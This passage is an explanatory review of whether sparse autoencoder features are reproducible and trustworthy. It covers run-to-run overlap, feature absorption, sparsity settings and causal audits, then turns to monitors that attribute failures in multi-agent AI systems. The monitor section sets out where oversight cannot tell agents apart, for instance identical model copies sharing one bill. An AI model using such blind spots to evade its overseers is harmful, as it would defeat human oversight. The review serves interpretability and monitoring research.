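For each pair of runs, they matched the columns one to one to maximize total cosine similarity. They then measured overlap as the number of features active in both runs divided by the number active in either. If each run has 40 active features and they share 23, the overlap is 23/57, or about 0.40. Two random sets of 40 would have an overlap of about 0.005. They also replaced the encoders with matching pursuit on each learned dictionary, to see whether disagreement came from the encoders or the dictionaries.

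| Data | SAE | Squared error | Overlap of active sets | Overlap using matching pursuit | Mean column similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| i.i.d. | TopK | 0.447 | 0.113 | 0.172 | 0.606 |
| i.i.d. | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.914 | 0.935 |
| i.i.d. | Regularised | 0.318 | 0.487 | 0.913 | 0.933 |
| i.i.d. | Multistep | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Mixture | TopK | 0.357 | 0.149 | 0.250 | 0.633 |
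| Mixture | AbsTopK | 0.303 | 0.393 | 0.675 | 0.804 |
| Mixture | Regularised | 0.319 | 0.497 | 0.706 | 0.843 |
| Mixture | Multistep | 0.040 | 0.873 | 0.877 | 0.932 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.398 | 0.350 | 0.813 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.631 | 0.398 | 0.873 |
| Pythia-160M | Regularised | 0.179 | 0.526 | 0.472 | 0.858 |
| Pythia-160M | Multistep | 0.148 | 0.375 | 0.343 | 0.797 |
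| DINOv2 | TopK | 0.217 | 0.519 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| DINOv2 | AbsTopK | 0.235 | 0.524 | 0.374 | 0.862 |
| DINOv2 | Regularised | 0.237 | 0.585 | 0.386 | 0.846 |
| DINOv2 | Multistep | 0.191 | 0.356 | 0.305 | 0.807 |

On the i.i.d. data, the overlap rose from 0.113 with TopK to 0.997 with the multistep encoder. Part of the improvement comes from how Nelson and colleagues made the data. The artificial activities can be negative, but a standard TopK SAE allows only positive ones. It therefore needed two opposite columns for each feature, or 8,192 in total, but had only 4,096.

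The rest of the improvement comes from the encoder. AbsTopK learned similar dictionaries in different runs, with a mean column similarity of 0.935. Matching pursuit found nearly the same active features with each of these dictionaries, but the one-pass encoders shared only about 26 of their 40 active features. With five steps, the encoders agreed as closely as matching pursuit did.

On real activations, the multistep encoder had the opposite effect. It reconstructed Pythia's activations with the lowest error, 0.148, but also had the lowest overlap, 0.375. AbsTopK had the highest overlap, 0.631, although its error was slightly higher than TopK's. These overlaps correspond to about 31 of 40 features shared using AbsTopK, 23 using TopK and 22 using the multistep encoder. The multistep encoder also had the lowest error and the lowest overlap on DINOv2.

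Nelson and colleagues suspect that training gets stuck in different solutions, though they also mention that 4,096 columns may be too few for real activations. While the error is still this large, a better fit doesn't have to bring more agreement, because several very different dictionaries may fit about equally well.

On both real networks, matching pursuit also agreed less between runs than the SAEs' own encoders did. If each set of activations had a single best explanation that both dictionaries captured, a good solver should have found it at least as reliably as a one-pass encoder. Some of the agreement between encoders may therefore come from how they choose among several acceptable explanations.

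### Why reported agreement ranges from 30% to 0.80

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia-160M with the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Song and colleagues, however, report an agreement of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M.

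These numbers measure different things. Song and colleagues match the dictionary columns of two runs and average their cosine similarities. Paulo and Belrose count a feature as shared only if its encoder row and its dictionary column both match the same feature in the other run, each with a similarity of at least 0.7. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6 for both the encoder row and the dictionary column, Song and colleagues would report an average of 0.80, while Paulo and Belrose would count only 50% of the features as shared.

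The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole gap, because about 83% of Song and colleagues' matched pairs had a column similarity above 0.58. Their SAEs also had half as many features (16,384 instead of 32,768) and were trained on a different layer. Song and colleagues chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement. Paulo and Belrose found that wider SAEs and larger values of k reduced the proportion of shared features, while longer training increased it.

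Nelson and colleagues add a third measure, the overlap of active sets. Their TopK SAEs on Pythia had a mean column similarity of 0.813, close to Song and colleagues' result, but shared only about 23 of 40 active features on a typical input. Column similarity may matter most to someone reusing a list of feature descriptions, but identifying which features were active when a model gave a particular answer also requires the active sets to agree.

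Findings also conflict on which kind of SAE is most consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that older ReLU SAEs agreed with one another more than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity. Song and colleagues found the reverse, partly because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active features that matched poorly.

Rare features are generally less reproducible than common ones. In Song and colleagues' TopK SAEs, features active at most 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. A safety researcher may be looking for a rare feature, so a high average across all features could be misleading.

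More training data can make SAEs' features match more closely even after reconstruction has stopped improving much. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on smaller samples with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on the language model Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the full SAE's rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the full SAE's with much less data. In their theory, additional data makes two runs agree only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique.

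### Are unstable features still useful?

Paulo and Belrose suggest treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than a complete list of what the network uses. Features found in only one run can still be easy to interpret. One such feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10, but an automatically written description of the feature scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting when it was active.

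Nelson and colleagues' results support this view for at least one use, *sparse probing*, which tests whether a few learned features are enough to detect a known concept in the activations. On Pythia-160M, all four kinds of SAE scored between 0.906 and 0.909, although their overlap between runs ranged from 0.375 to 0.631. AbsTopK was the most consistent between runs but had the lowest probing score, by a negligible margin. Consistency also didn't predict success in a test of removing an unwanted correlation from a classifier, where TopK scored 0.381, AbsTopK 0.330 and the multistep version 0.293. Nelson and colleagues note that this test may favour TopK because the test works by setting features to zero.

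If an engineer has checked on labelled examples that one SAE detects a concept, it may not matter that another training run would use a different feature. Song and colleagues accept that features from a single run are useful for exploration but argue that scientific claims need a measured level of stability. Otherwise, researchers would have to interpret every new SAE from scratch and couldn't easily check each other's findings.

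Instability is a more serious problem for anyone who wants a complete list of features, for example to show that a model has no feature for deceiving people. Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs trained from different seeds and found that about 35% of a typical SAE's features still appeared in none of the other eight. A concept's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't represent it.

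Some unstable features may be different descriptions of the same thing. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that such features contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in low-dimensional spaces that do recur between runs. As in the earlier case of two components that always act together, the readings may determine a plane but not the directions within it. Researchers may then know that something in that plane was active, even if they can't assign the activity to particular features.

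### Agreement and truth

Nelson and colleagues argue that two SAEs that find different candidate mechanisms can't both be correct. An experiment by Song and colleagues suggests that this is too strict for features. They generated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs whose dictionaries had 160 columns. The best-matching 80 columns had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but the similarity between two runs was only 0.77. Each SAE had found nearly all the true features, and the runs differed in how they used the spare columns, so low agreement can mean that the dictionary is too large.

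Low agreement between runs can also mean that the dictionary is too small. With 80 columns for 800 true features, similarity to the true features fell to 0.75 and agreement between runs to 0.60. Since nobody knows how many features a real network has, we can't tell from the agreement score alone which problem an SAE has.

SAEs can agree closely for a reason unrelated to the network's features, such as starting from the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had started from the same seed. Another group used that collection to match features across neighbouring layers, and the similarity it found may have come partly from the shared seed.

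Independent runs can also make the same mistake. In Cui and colleagues' example with activities of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3), every SAE that reaches the solution they describe returns (0.3, 0, 0), so the runs agree perfectly but all miss two active features. The same problem can arise when two features are always active together at equal strength. An SAE can represent both with a single column halfway between them, which frees one of its k active entries for something else. Training favors merging them in every run, so training more SAEs on the same data wouldn't reveal the mistake. To separate the two features, researchers would need inputs in which one appears without the other.

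## Which assumptions break down inside trained networks?

Two features that are always active together are an extreme case of dependence. More often, one feature implies the other but not the reverse. For example, the word "short" always starts with S, but so do many other words. Dictionary learning relies on features appearing in many different combinations, but the feature for "short" never appears without the feature for "starts with S".

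### When one feature implies another

Suppose feature 2 is active only when feature 1 is, and each has an activity of 1 when active. Let a₁ and a₂ be their directions, perpendicular and of length 1. The data then contain only two kinds of nonzero activation, a₁ and a₁ + a₂, and two dictionaries reproduce both exactly:

| Columns | Activities for a₁ | Activities for a₁ + a₂ |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ and a₂ (true) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
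| a₁ and a₁ + a₂ | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The second dictionary is sparser. If feature 1 is active in 25% of inputs and feature 2 in 5%, the true dictionary averages 0.30 active entries per input and the second averages 0.25, so training for sparsity favours the wrong one. The second dictionary's first entry looks like a detector for feature 1 but switches off whenever feature 2 is active, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that feature 1 was absent from those inputs.

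Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, call this *feature absorption*, because the column for feature 2 has absorbed the direction of feature 1. They trained an SAE on artificial data with these frequencies, and it learned the sparser dictionary. They also prove that the sparsity penalty falls steadily on the way from the true dictionary to the absorbed one, while the reconstruction stays perfect. In their proof, the second column can grow longer, which by itself lowers the activities. But the penalty still falls if all columns must have length 1, since the activities for a₁ + a₂ then add up to 2 in the true dictionary and about 1.41 in the absorbed one.

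We can't tell from the activations alone which dictionary is right. If the network had two mutually exclusive features with directions a₁ and a₁ + a₂, it would produce the same activations. We know from its spelling, not from the activations, that "short" starts with S.

Chanin and colleagues found such a case in Gemma-2-2B. One learned feature detected words starting with S fairly well, but it was inactive on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's column had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's similarity. But the "short" feature was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off greatly reduced the model's preference for the letter S, but had no significant effect after they had removed the "starts with S" direction from its column.

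They measured how often this happens as follows:

1. Train a linear classifier, or *probe*, to read a word's first letter from the activations.
2. Find the learned features that best track each letter.
3. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all these features are inactive.
4. Estimate which other learned feature matters most to the model's answer. Count the word as absorbed if that feature points partly in the probe's direction and clearly matters more than any other.
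5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and the rate rose with dictionary size and sparsity. Their count understates absorption because it leaves out words on which the main feature is still weakly active. This *partial absorption* appears in their artificial data when the strength of feature 1 varies, or when feature 2 occasionally occurs without feature 1.

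*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, uses a score that can include partial absorption. The score is the share of the letter's direction that comes from absorbing features rather than the main ones, so a word scores 50% if each supplies half. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), SAEs on four layers of Gemma-2-2B have average scores of 24 to 36, apparently in per cent, with a spread of about 20 points. Absorption is therefore common for first letters, but these scores don't measure how common it is for other concepts.

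Independent features can also merge into a single column. With three colours and three shapes, six columns can describe every picture using two active entries, while nine merged columns such as "red triangle" need only one active entry per picture. *Tree SAE* (2026) checks for merging by averaging each column's highest cosine similarity to another column. Merging raises this average because columns such as "red triangle" and "red circle" share the direction for red.

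The opposite failure is also possible, where the general feature survives and the specific ones disappear. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption as well. Suppose "apple" and "banana" share a "fruit" direction, each also has its own perpendicular part with a squared length of 0.25, and both are active. Two separate columns reproduce the activation exactly. A single "fruit" column leaves a squared error of 0.5 but saves one active entry, so it is the better choice if an active entry costs more than 0.5. With k specific features active, each with a part of squared length α², the threshold is

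α²k / (k − 1).

The formula matched all 30 of Zhang and colleagues' synthetic settings to within 15%, but that test compares the same two costs the formula is derived from. Trained TopK SAEs are a better test, and in 12 of 16 settings they switched within one active entry of the prediction. On Pythia-160M, word families also followed the predicted order, with correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers. The team developed these measures after finding that its preregistered one depended mainly on family size, but it then tested the new measures on new families.

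*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) proposes a training method meant to prevent absorption. A Matryoshka SAE is trained to reconstruct each activation several times, starting with a small part of its dictionary and then using larger and larger parts. If the first part contains only the column a₁, its reconstruction of the activation a₁ + a₂ has a squared error of 2 when that column is inactive and 1 when it is active. Training therefore discourages leaving the column inactive, as absorption would.

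In an artificial hierarchy of features, the Matryoshka SAE kept the general features active, while a standard SAE absorbed them. On Gemma-2-2B, the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption and less merging at the same sparsity, but slightly worse reconstruction. The method can still mix features. With the frequencies above, the single column that best reconstructs both kinds of activation lies along a₁ + 0.24·a₂ rather than a₁.

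### When k is too low or too high

Restricting an SAE to too few active entries has a similar effect. Suppose features 1 and 2 are perpendicular and have an activity of 1 when active. Feature 1 is active alone in 15% of inputs, feature 2 alone in another 15%, both in 20%, and neither in the rest. If the SAE allows only one active entry (k = 1), the true dictionary misses one feature whenever both are active, so its average squared error is 0.20. Tilting the columns towards each other, to the directions (2,1) and (1,2), halves the error to 0.10, because the SAE then reconstructs pairs much better and single features only slightly worse.

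Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, tested this with 50 perpendicular features in 100 channels. Recovery should have been easy because there was no superposition. On average, 11 features were active at once, and an SAE with an average of 11 active entries recovered the features exactly. With an average of 5, every column was a mixture of features, and with 18, some were mixtures but many were still correct.

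With a limit of 5 active entries, the wrong SAE had a squared error of 2.73 and the true dictionary had 4.88. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when this limit, k, is too low, training moves away from the true dictionary even if it starts there. Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given sparsity, which in this case would have led them to choose the wrong SAE over the true dictionary.

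The mixing follows the correlations between features. Features that tend to occur together get mixed with the same sign, and features that tend to exclude each other get mixed with opposite signs. For example, a learned feature for French poetry may include the Harry Potter feature with a negative sign. Using it to steer a model towards French poetry would also push the model away from Harry Potter, perhaps into activations that never occur naturally.

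In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a small network to compress 32 features into eight channels. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22. Bal then used TopK SAEs with 128 columns to try to recover those 22. A feature counted as matched if the absolute cosine similarity between its direction and some column was at least 0.90.

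| k | Squared error | Share of features matched |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| 9 | 0.0006 | 23% |
| 13 | 0.0003 | 11% |

As k rose from 4 to 13, the reconstruction error fell by a factor of 34, but the matches almost disappeared. In eight dimensions, 128 random columns would match any given feature about 11% of the time, so the SAE with the best reconstruction was no better than chance at finding the features. The settings at the bottom of the table are extreme, since k is larger than the number of channels.

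In real networks, nobody knows the right k. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest comparing the columns with each other, because mixing makes them more alike. In their artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between columns was lowest at the true value of 11. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply when the average number of active entries fell below about 200. SAEs near that point also did best at sparse probing. They conclude that most published SAEs are too sparse, since averages below 100 are very common.

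But Chanin and colleagues had found that first-letter features on Gemma-2-2B were cleanest with about 25 to 50 active entries (k) in the earlier layers and 50 to 100 in the later ones. Rare letters such as Z did best at the lowest values. The two studies used different kinds of SAE and different tasks, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but they suggest that no single k suits every feature. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also suspect that 750 active entries was too many for some learned features and too few for others. They recommend their similarity measure mainly for ruling out clearly wrong values of k.

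Training can reduce the problem. JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, stayed near the correct sparsity on the artificial data over a wide range of penalties. Starting with too many active entries also helps: an SAE that began training with 20 and gradually moved to the correct 11 still learned the right features, while many columns stayed wrong in one that began with 2.

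### Features that need more than one direction

The model x = As gives each feature one direction and one activity. Joshua Engels and colleagues argue in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2025) that some concepts don't fit this. Their best-known example is the days of the week, which lie around a circle in the activations of several language models. They intervened on these circles and found that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

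If a network represents the days of the week as seven evenly spaced points, an SAE can reconstruct them exactly by using seven columns and activating one at a time. The list of active features then shows which day it is, but not that Tuesday is next to Wednesday. A researcher may therefore report seven separate features and miss the structure the network uses to calculate.

A continuous circle, such as the time of day, is harder to divide into separate features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) with 24 evenly spaced columns and one active entry misses only about 0.6% of the squared length. If every time is equally common, rotating all 24 columns by the same angle leaves this error unchanged. The boundaries between the learned features are arbitrary, so two SAEs could divide the day differently.

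The dispute is partly about what counts as a feature. Engels and colleagues treat a circle as a single two-dimensional feature if no change of coordinates splits it into independent parts or parts that don't occur together. A defender of SAEs can reply that the seven columns still contain the circle. The columns for neighbouring days have a cosine similarity of 0.62, and those for days three apart have a similarity of −0.90, so a researcher can reconstruct the order of the days by comparing the columns.

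Circular features are also compatible with linear mixing. A point on a circle can add to the contributions of other features like any other vector, as long as the dictionary gives the circle two columns and counts them as one component. The observer can then identify the plane of the circle, but the choice of axes within it is arbitrary. The evidence for circular features covers only some concepts, so we can't infer from it what share of a network's features need more than one direction.

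### Mixing that isn't linear

The linear model also assumes that features don't change each other's contributions. Suppose features 1 and 2 are each on or off, and the network adds an extra vector a₃ whenever both are on. A linear dictionary can fit this perfectly by adding a₃ as a third column, but this can hide the nonlinear mixing, because the researcher would then report the interaction as a third feature.

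Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite another study, by Engels and colleagues, that found that SAEs' reconstruction errors may be partly nonlinear. This is some evidence that the linear model x = As doesn't describe activations completely, but it doesn't show what the correct model is.

Allowing any smooth, reversible mixing creates a more serious problem. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is then not enough to identify the components. For example, the activities of two independent Gaussian components, each with a variance of 1, can be plotted as points. Rotating each point around the origin by 90 degrees for every unit of distance from it moves (1,0) to (0,1) and (2,0) to (−2,0).

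The original cloud of points is equally dense in every direction, and each ring only rotates, so the new cloud has the same distribution and its components are also independent. An observer who sees a nonlinear mixture of the original pair can explain it equally well as a different mixture of the new pair, and more data of the same kind doesn't help them choose. Where component 1 was active under one explanation, it may have been component 2 under the other. The same construction works for other continuous distributions, because the observer can first stretch each component until it is Gaussian.

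As with linear mixing, recordings under different conditions can help if each reading is labeled with its condition. If component 1 varies more in one condition, the cloud there is an ellipse, and the twist bends it, so the new components are no longer independent. Hyvärinen and other researchers have proved that nonlinear mixtures are identifiable if the components' distributions vary enough and the readings have either such labels or a suitable order in time. These results usually assume at least as many channels as components, so they don't cover superposition. For a language model, the labeled conditions would also have to change thousands of features in sufficiently different ways.

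The reasons for using a linear dictionary are mostly practical. Later layers begin by applying linear maps to the activations, so individual directions can affect what the network computes even if a list of them leaves out some interactions.

### Controls with random directions

A high score is evidence that a method recovered features only if a method that can't have found them scores lower. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, who constrained SAEs to keep their directions close to their random starting values. These SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, which test, for example, whether a written description predicts when a learned feature is active, or how editing along its direction changes the output.

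Another control is to train an SAE normally on a network with random weights. Thomas Heap and colleagues did this in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) and found that automated interpretability scores were similar for trained and random transformers.

These controls show that a convincing description of an SAE feature isn't evidence that the network learned the feature or uses it. The feature may still be meaningful, because a random network receives real text and different words produce different activations, so an SAE can find a real pattern that comes from the input. To support the claim that a network learned or uses a feature, researchers need a measure on which the trained network and the trained SAE clearly beat their random versions.

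The usefulness of a random baseline also depends on the number of dimensions. A cosine similarity of 0.90 can easily occur by chance in Bal's eight-channel network, but is practically impossible with a random column in a 768-dimensional layer, so a match at that threshold is much stronger evidence in the larger layer.

### The 2026 causal audit

Even an almost perfect match doesn't show that a learned feature responds to the right thing, because the match compares a feature's direction with a column of the dictionary, while the encoder determines when the learned feature is active. To test the response, Bal presented each of the 22 features alone 500 times and recorded how often the best-matching learned feature was active. Bal also switched that learned feature off, or forced it on, and measured the effect on the network's output.

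Bal calls a learned feature *causally inert* if it was never active when its matching feature was present. In the first run, this applied to 2 of 22 matches for the SAE with k = 4 and to 17 of 22 for the SAE with k = 13. The abstract reports the second result as "up to 77%" of the features that pass the 0.90 threshold. But the 77% is a share of all 22 matches, including the poor ones, and Bal names only one of the 17 as passing the threshold.

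A second run with stricter control over the computation gave much lower figures. Of the features that passed the threshold, 2 of 22 were inert for k = 4 and 3 of 18 for k = 13. At k = 13, 18 of 22 features (82%) passed, compared with an average of 11% over three earlier runs. Bal attributes the jump to the new procedure converging to different weights, but this seems a weak explanation when the three earlier runs varied by only about 6 points. The 77% is not a reliable estimate of how often SAE features fail.

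The result for k = 4 was the same in both runs. Both inert matches involved two features that pointed in almost exactly opposite directions. For example, features 1 and 8 had the same best-matching column, which pointed along feature 1 and directly away from feature 8. It counted as a match for both because matching used the absolute cosine similarity. Since activities in this SAE can't be negative, the learned feature was active for feature 1 and never for feature 8.

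Matching that accounted for sign would have rejected the second pairing. The audit also checked only the closest column for each feature, so another of the 128 columns may have represented feature 8 correctly. The inert match therefore doesn't prove that the SAE missed feature 8, though anyone using that column to monitor the feature could fail to detect it. Forcing the column's activity to a negative value raised the network's output for feature 8 very selectively, which shows that a column can be useful for steering a feature even if it can't detect it.

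The opposite features still partly cancel when both are active, even if each has its own column. In an example from Cui and colleagues, activities of 1.0 and 0.8 are recovered as 0.2 and 0. A third feature, with its own channel and an activity of 0.5, then looks like the strongest of the three, although it is the weakest. Cui and colleagues propose giving less weight in training to channels that many features share. This can't restore activities that have cancelled, but they report that it makes learned features easier to interpret.

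Bal also audited a published SAE for GPT-2 small using 83 concepts, each with eight positive and eight negative example prompts. Only seven concepts had a match with an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.5, and one of those seven was inert. With so few cases, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate of inert matches runs from below 1% to about 58%.

One column was the closest match for eight of the 83 concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. This may be a fault in the SAE, or it may come from the prompts. Bal estimated each concept's direction by subtracting the average activation on the negative prompts from the average on the positive ones, so the directions for different concepts can reflect irrelevant properties that their prompts share. In an earlier test, adding concepts with prompts built from a common template increased the number of shared matches, which suggests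 that the prompts are at least part of the cause.

For practical use, Bal recommends the narrower claim that a learned feature can flag cases for closer review if someone has tested it for that purpose. A feature used for monitoring should be active when the concept is present, while one used for steering should change the output as intended. The test has to be repeated whenever the SAE is retrained.

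### Checks for each failure

Artificial data with known features gives the most direct check of a training method, because researchers can count how many features it recovers. Researchers have used such tests to discover absorption and the effects of a wrong k, and to show that changes in training can help. But the data usually follows the linear model, often with perpendicular features, so a method can succeed on it and still fail on a real network. Failure on such data does indicate a serious problem with the method.

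On real networks, each failure needs its own check:

| Possible failure | Check | Reconstruction error when it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Use a labelled probe to find cases where the learned feature should be active but isn't | Unchanged, or lower at the same k |
| k too low | Train at several values of k and compare the similarity between columns | Lower than for the true dictionary at that k |
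| k too high | The same comparison, plus tests on labelled concepts | Usually lower than at the correct k |
| A circle split into separate features | Plot the activations in the space spanned by groups of related columns | Can be close to zero |
| Interaction between features | Compare the effect of two features together with the sum of their separate effects | Can be zero if the dictionary has a column for the combination |
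| Match that is never active | Present the concept and count how often the learned feature is active | Not affected by which column the researcher picks |

A low reconstruction error doesn't rule out any of these failures, and optimising for it can make some of them worse. Most of the checks also need a list of concepts to test. Researchers can look for absorption of "starts with S" because they already know which words start with S, but they have no list of the concepts that the network uses but people haven't named.

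## Can a monitor tell which agent or module caused a failure?

Engineers who build a system from several AI agents know which agents it contains and can often record each one separately. When they can't, the agents become hidden components. For example, one bill may cover all the agents, or the log may include what each agent wrote but not what it read.

In the model x = As, each agent or module is a component, and its activity is how much it does or how far it departs from normal. Each total or record that a monitor can read is a channel. How well the model fits depends on how the agents' outputs combine.

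### Which outputs add up

A system's total resource use is usually the sum of what each agent uses. If three agents use 2,000, 5,000 and 1,000 tokens (the pieces of text for which model providers charge), the bill is for 8,000. The same is true of computing time, energy and server requests, unless the agents affect each other's use. For example, if the agents share a cache, the second one to open a web page may add nothing to the total.

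A vote tally is also a sum of individual contributions, but the resulting decision is not. If seven agents vote and the wrong answer wins 4 to 3, the tally is a sum of seven zeros and ones, and any of the four agents in the majority could have changed the outcome by switching sides. If it wins 5 to 2, no single agent could have changed the outcome, although each agent in the majority still contributed one vote.

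When one agent rewrites another's text, the result is not a weighted sum of their contributions, because the original writer's contribution has no fixed weight. Numerical outputs can also combine in a nonlinear way. Suppose one agent reports a company's revenue as $40 million, another reports that it has 800 employees, and a third divides the two to get $50,000 per employee. If the revenue agent wrongly reports $50 million, the answer becomes $62,500. If the staff agent wrongly reports 640 employees, the answer is also $62,500. Each mistake alone adds $12,500, but together they add $28,125.

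A linear monitor is therefore better suited to tracking side effects, such as resource use, than to checking the answer itself. It could detect an agent stuck in a loop, but an agent may use no more resources to write a false sentence than a true one.

### What a monitor could do with totals

Suppose a monitor sees only three totals for a system of four agents. The engineers have run each agent by itself and measured what one unit of extra work adds to each total:

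| Agent | Thousands of tokens | Web requests | Program runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Searcher | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Coder | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Fact-checker | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Each row of this table is one agent's column in A. The monitor subtracts normal use from the totals and tries to explain what is left, assuming that agents can do more work than usual but not less.

If the excess is (3,6,0), the only explanation is that the searcher did three extra units of work, so the monitor can rule out the other three agents. As in the earlier example with three channels, most readings from two active agents also have only one explanation that involves two or fewer agents.

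An excess of (2,2,2) is one of the exceptions. The planner and the fact-checker could each have done one extra unit, or the searcher and the coder could have. Mixtures of these two explanations, with all four agents active, fit equally well. A monitor can't tell which explanation is right, so it should report both pairs.

No combination of the four agents explains an excess of (0,4,0), because every agent that makes web requests also uses tokens. Either something outside the list is making the requests or an agent has started working differently. The monitor can flag this excess without identifying its cause.

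This monitor is a proposal. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) reviews many ways of diagnosing failed runs, and none of those it describes separates mixed totals as this monitor would. One method, FAMAS, uses "spectrum analysis", but that is a software-testing term for comparing which parts of a program ran in failed and successful runs.

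Even in a working version, the columns may change whenever engineers edit a prompt or a provider updates a model, so the engineers would have to measure them again. The monitor would also detect unusual activity without identifying its cause. For example, a searcher may repeat the same search many times because the planner asked for a page that doesn't exist.

### Two copies of one model

Now suppose the engineers add a second searcher, with the same model and the same instructions as the first. Both have the column (1,2,0). If their activities are s₁ and s₂, their combined contribution to the channels is

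s₁·(1,2,0) + s₂·(1,2,0) = (s₁ + s₂)·(1,2,0).

From an excess of (3,6,0), the monitor can now infer only that s₁ + s₂ = 3. Either copy could have done all the extra work, or they could have shared it in any proportion. Raising one copy's activity and lowering the other's by the same amount changes no channel, so the spark of A falls to 2. Even if the monitor assumes that only one agent was active, it can't tell which copy it was.

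Longer recordings don't help, and neither do more totals to which both copies contribute equally. The same problem arises if the columns are parallel but differ in length. For example, if the second copy adds twice as much to every channel per unit of activity, the monitor can determine s₁ + 2s₂ but neither activity by itself. If each copy can only be working normally or failing, and both have the same effect, the monitor can tell from the total how many are failing but not which ones.

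Engineers can separate the copies by adding a channel in which their weights differ. They could give each copy its own API key, a code that identifies the caller to an online service. In a count of the web requests made with the first copy's key, that copy has a weight of 2 and the second has a weight of 0. If the count is 6 in the example, the first copy did all the extra work. Without such a channel, the monitor can still attribute the excess to the searchers as a group.

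Two agents that run on the same model may not have parallel columns, because one may plan while the other writes programs, and these jobs use resources differently. Two different models doing the same job may have almost parallel columns, so a small measurement error could switch the blame from one to the other.

### What language models find in traces

Most research on failures in multi-agent systems instead has a language model read the trace and name the agent and step responsible. Researchers call this *failure attribution*. It doesn't need a linear model, so it can handle agents that rewrite each other's text, but it has no theorem about when the answer is unique.

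Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, tested how much the result depends on what the trace records. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs from three systems:

- **Captain-Agent** (85 runs) assembles a new team of agents for each task.
- **Magentic-One** (91 runs) has a fixed team under a central orchestrator.
- **SWE-Agent** (44 runs) is a single programming agent, in which planning, coordination and tool use count as separate components.

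For every step, the trace contains the acting component's input and output, along with metadata such as the list of agents, their instructions, their tools and the system's code. Three experienced developers labelled the component responsible for each failure and the decisive step. Their agreement in the first round, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues also write that they divided the runs among the developers in this round, so it isn't clear how many runs these figures cover. The developers then discussed uncertain cases until they agreed.

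The main experiments used GPT-4o, an older model, and gave it the correct answer to the task or the test results. It could look up individual steps before deciding. The table shows how often it matched the developers' labels:

| Available to the model | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and metadata | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
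| Full trace | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Full trace and re-running | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Chen and colleagues report a 76% improvement in identifying the step at fault when a monitor has full traces instead of outputs alone. This is a relative increase, equal to about 13 percentage points. Inputs help because they show what information an agent had when it acted. If the writing agent gives a wrong figure, its input shows whether it received that figure or introduced it.

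In the re-running experiment, the model proposes up to three suspect steps and what each should have produced. The program then replays the run, changes the input at a suspect step to steer the agent away from the mistake, and checks the next three steps. Because the replay stops there, it tests whether the agents' behaviour improves over those steps, not whether the task would have succeeded. Based on the published percentages, re-running adds about six correctly identified steps across the 220 runs. This is a small gain, and it doesn't show what a full replay could achieve.

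Without the correct answer, the figures for full traces fall to 59.1% for the agent and 26.1% for the step. Re-running raises them to 60.6% and 27.6%. These figures are more relevant to everyday monitoring, since people often use AI agents because they don't know the answer.

The agent score also needs a baseline. Agents that browse the web, edit code or otherwise act on the outside world cause about half of the failures in TraceElephant. In a system with only one such agent, a monitor that blamed it every time might be right about half the time without reading anything.

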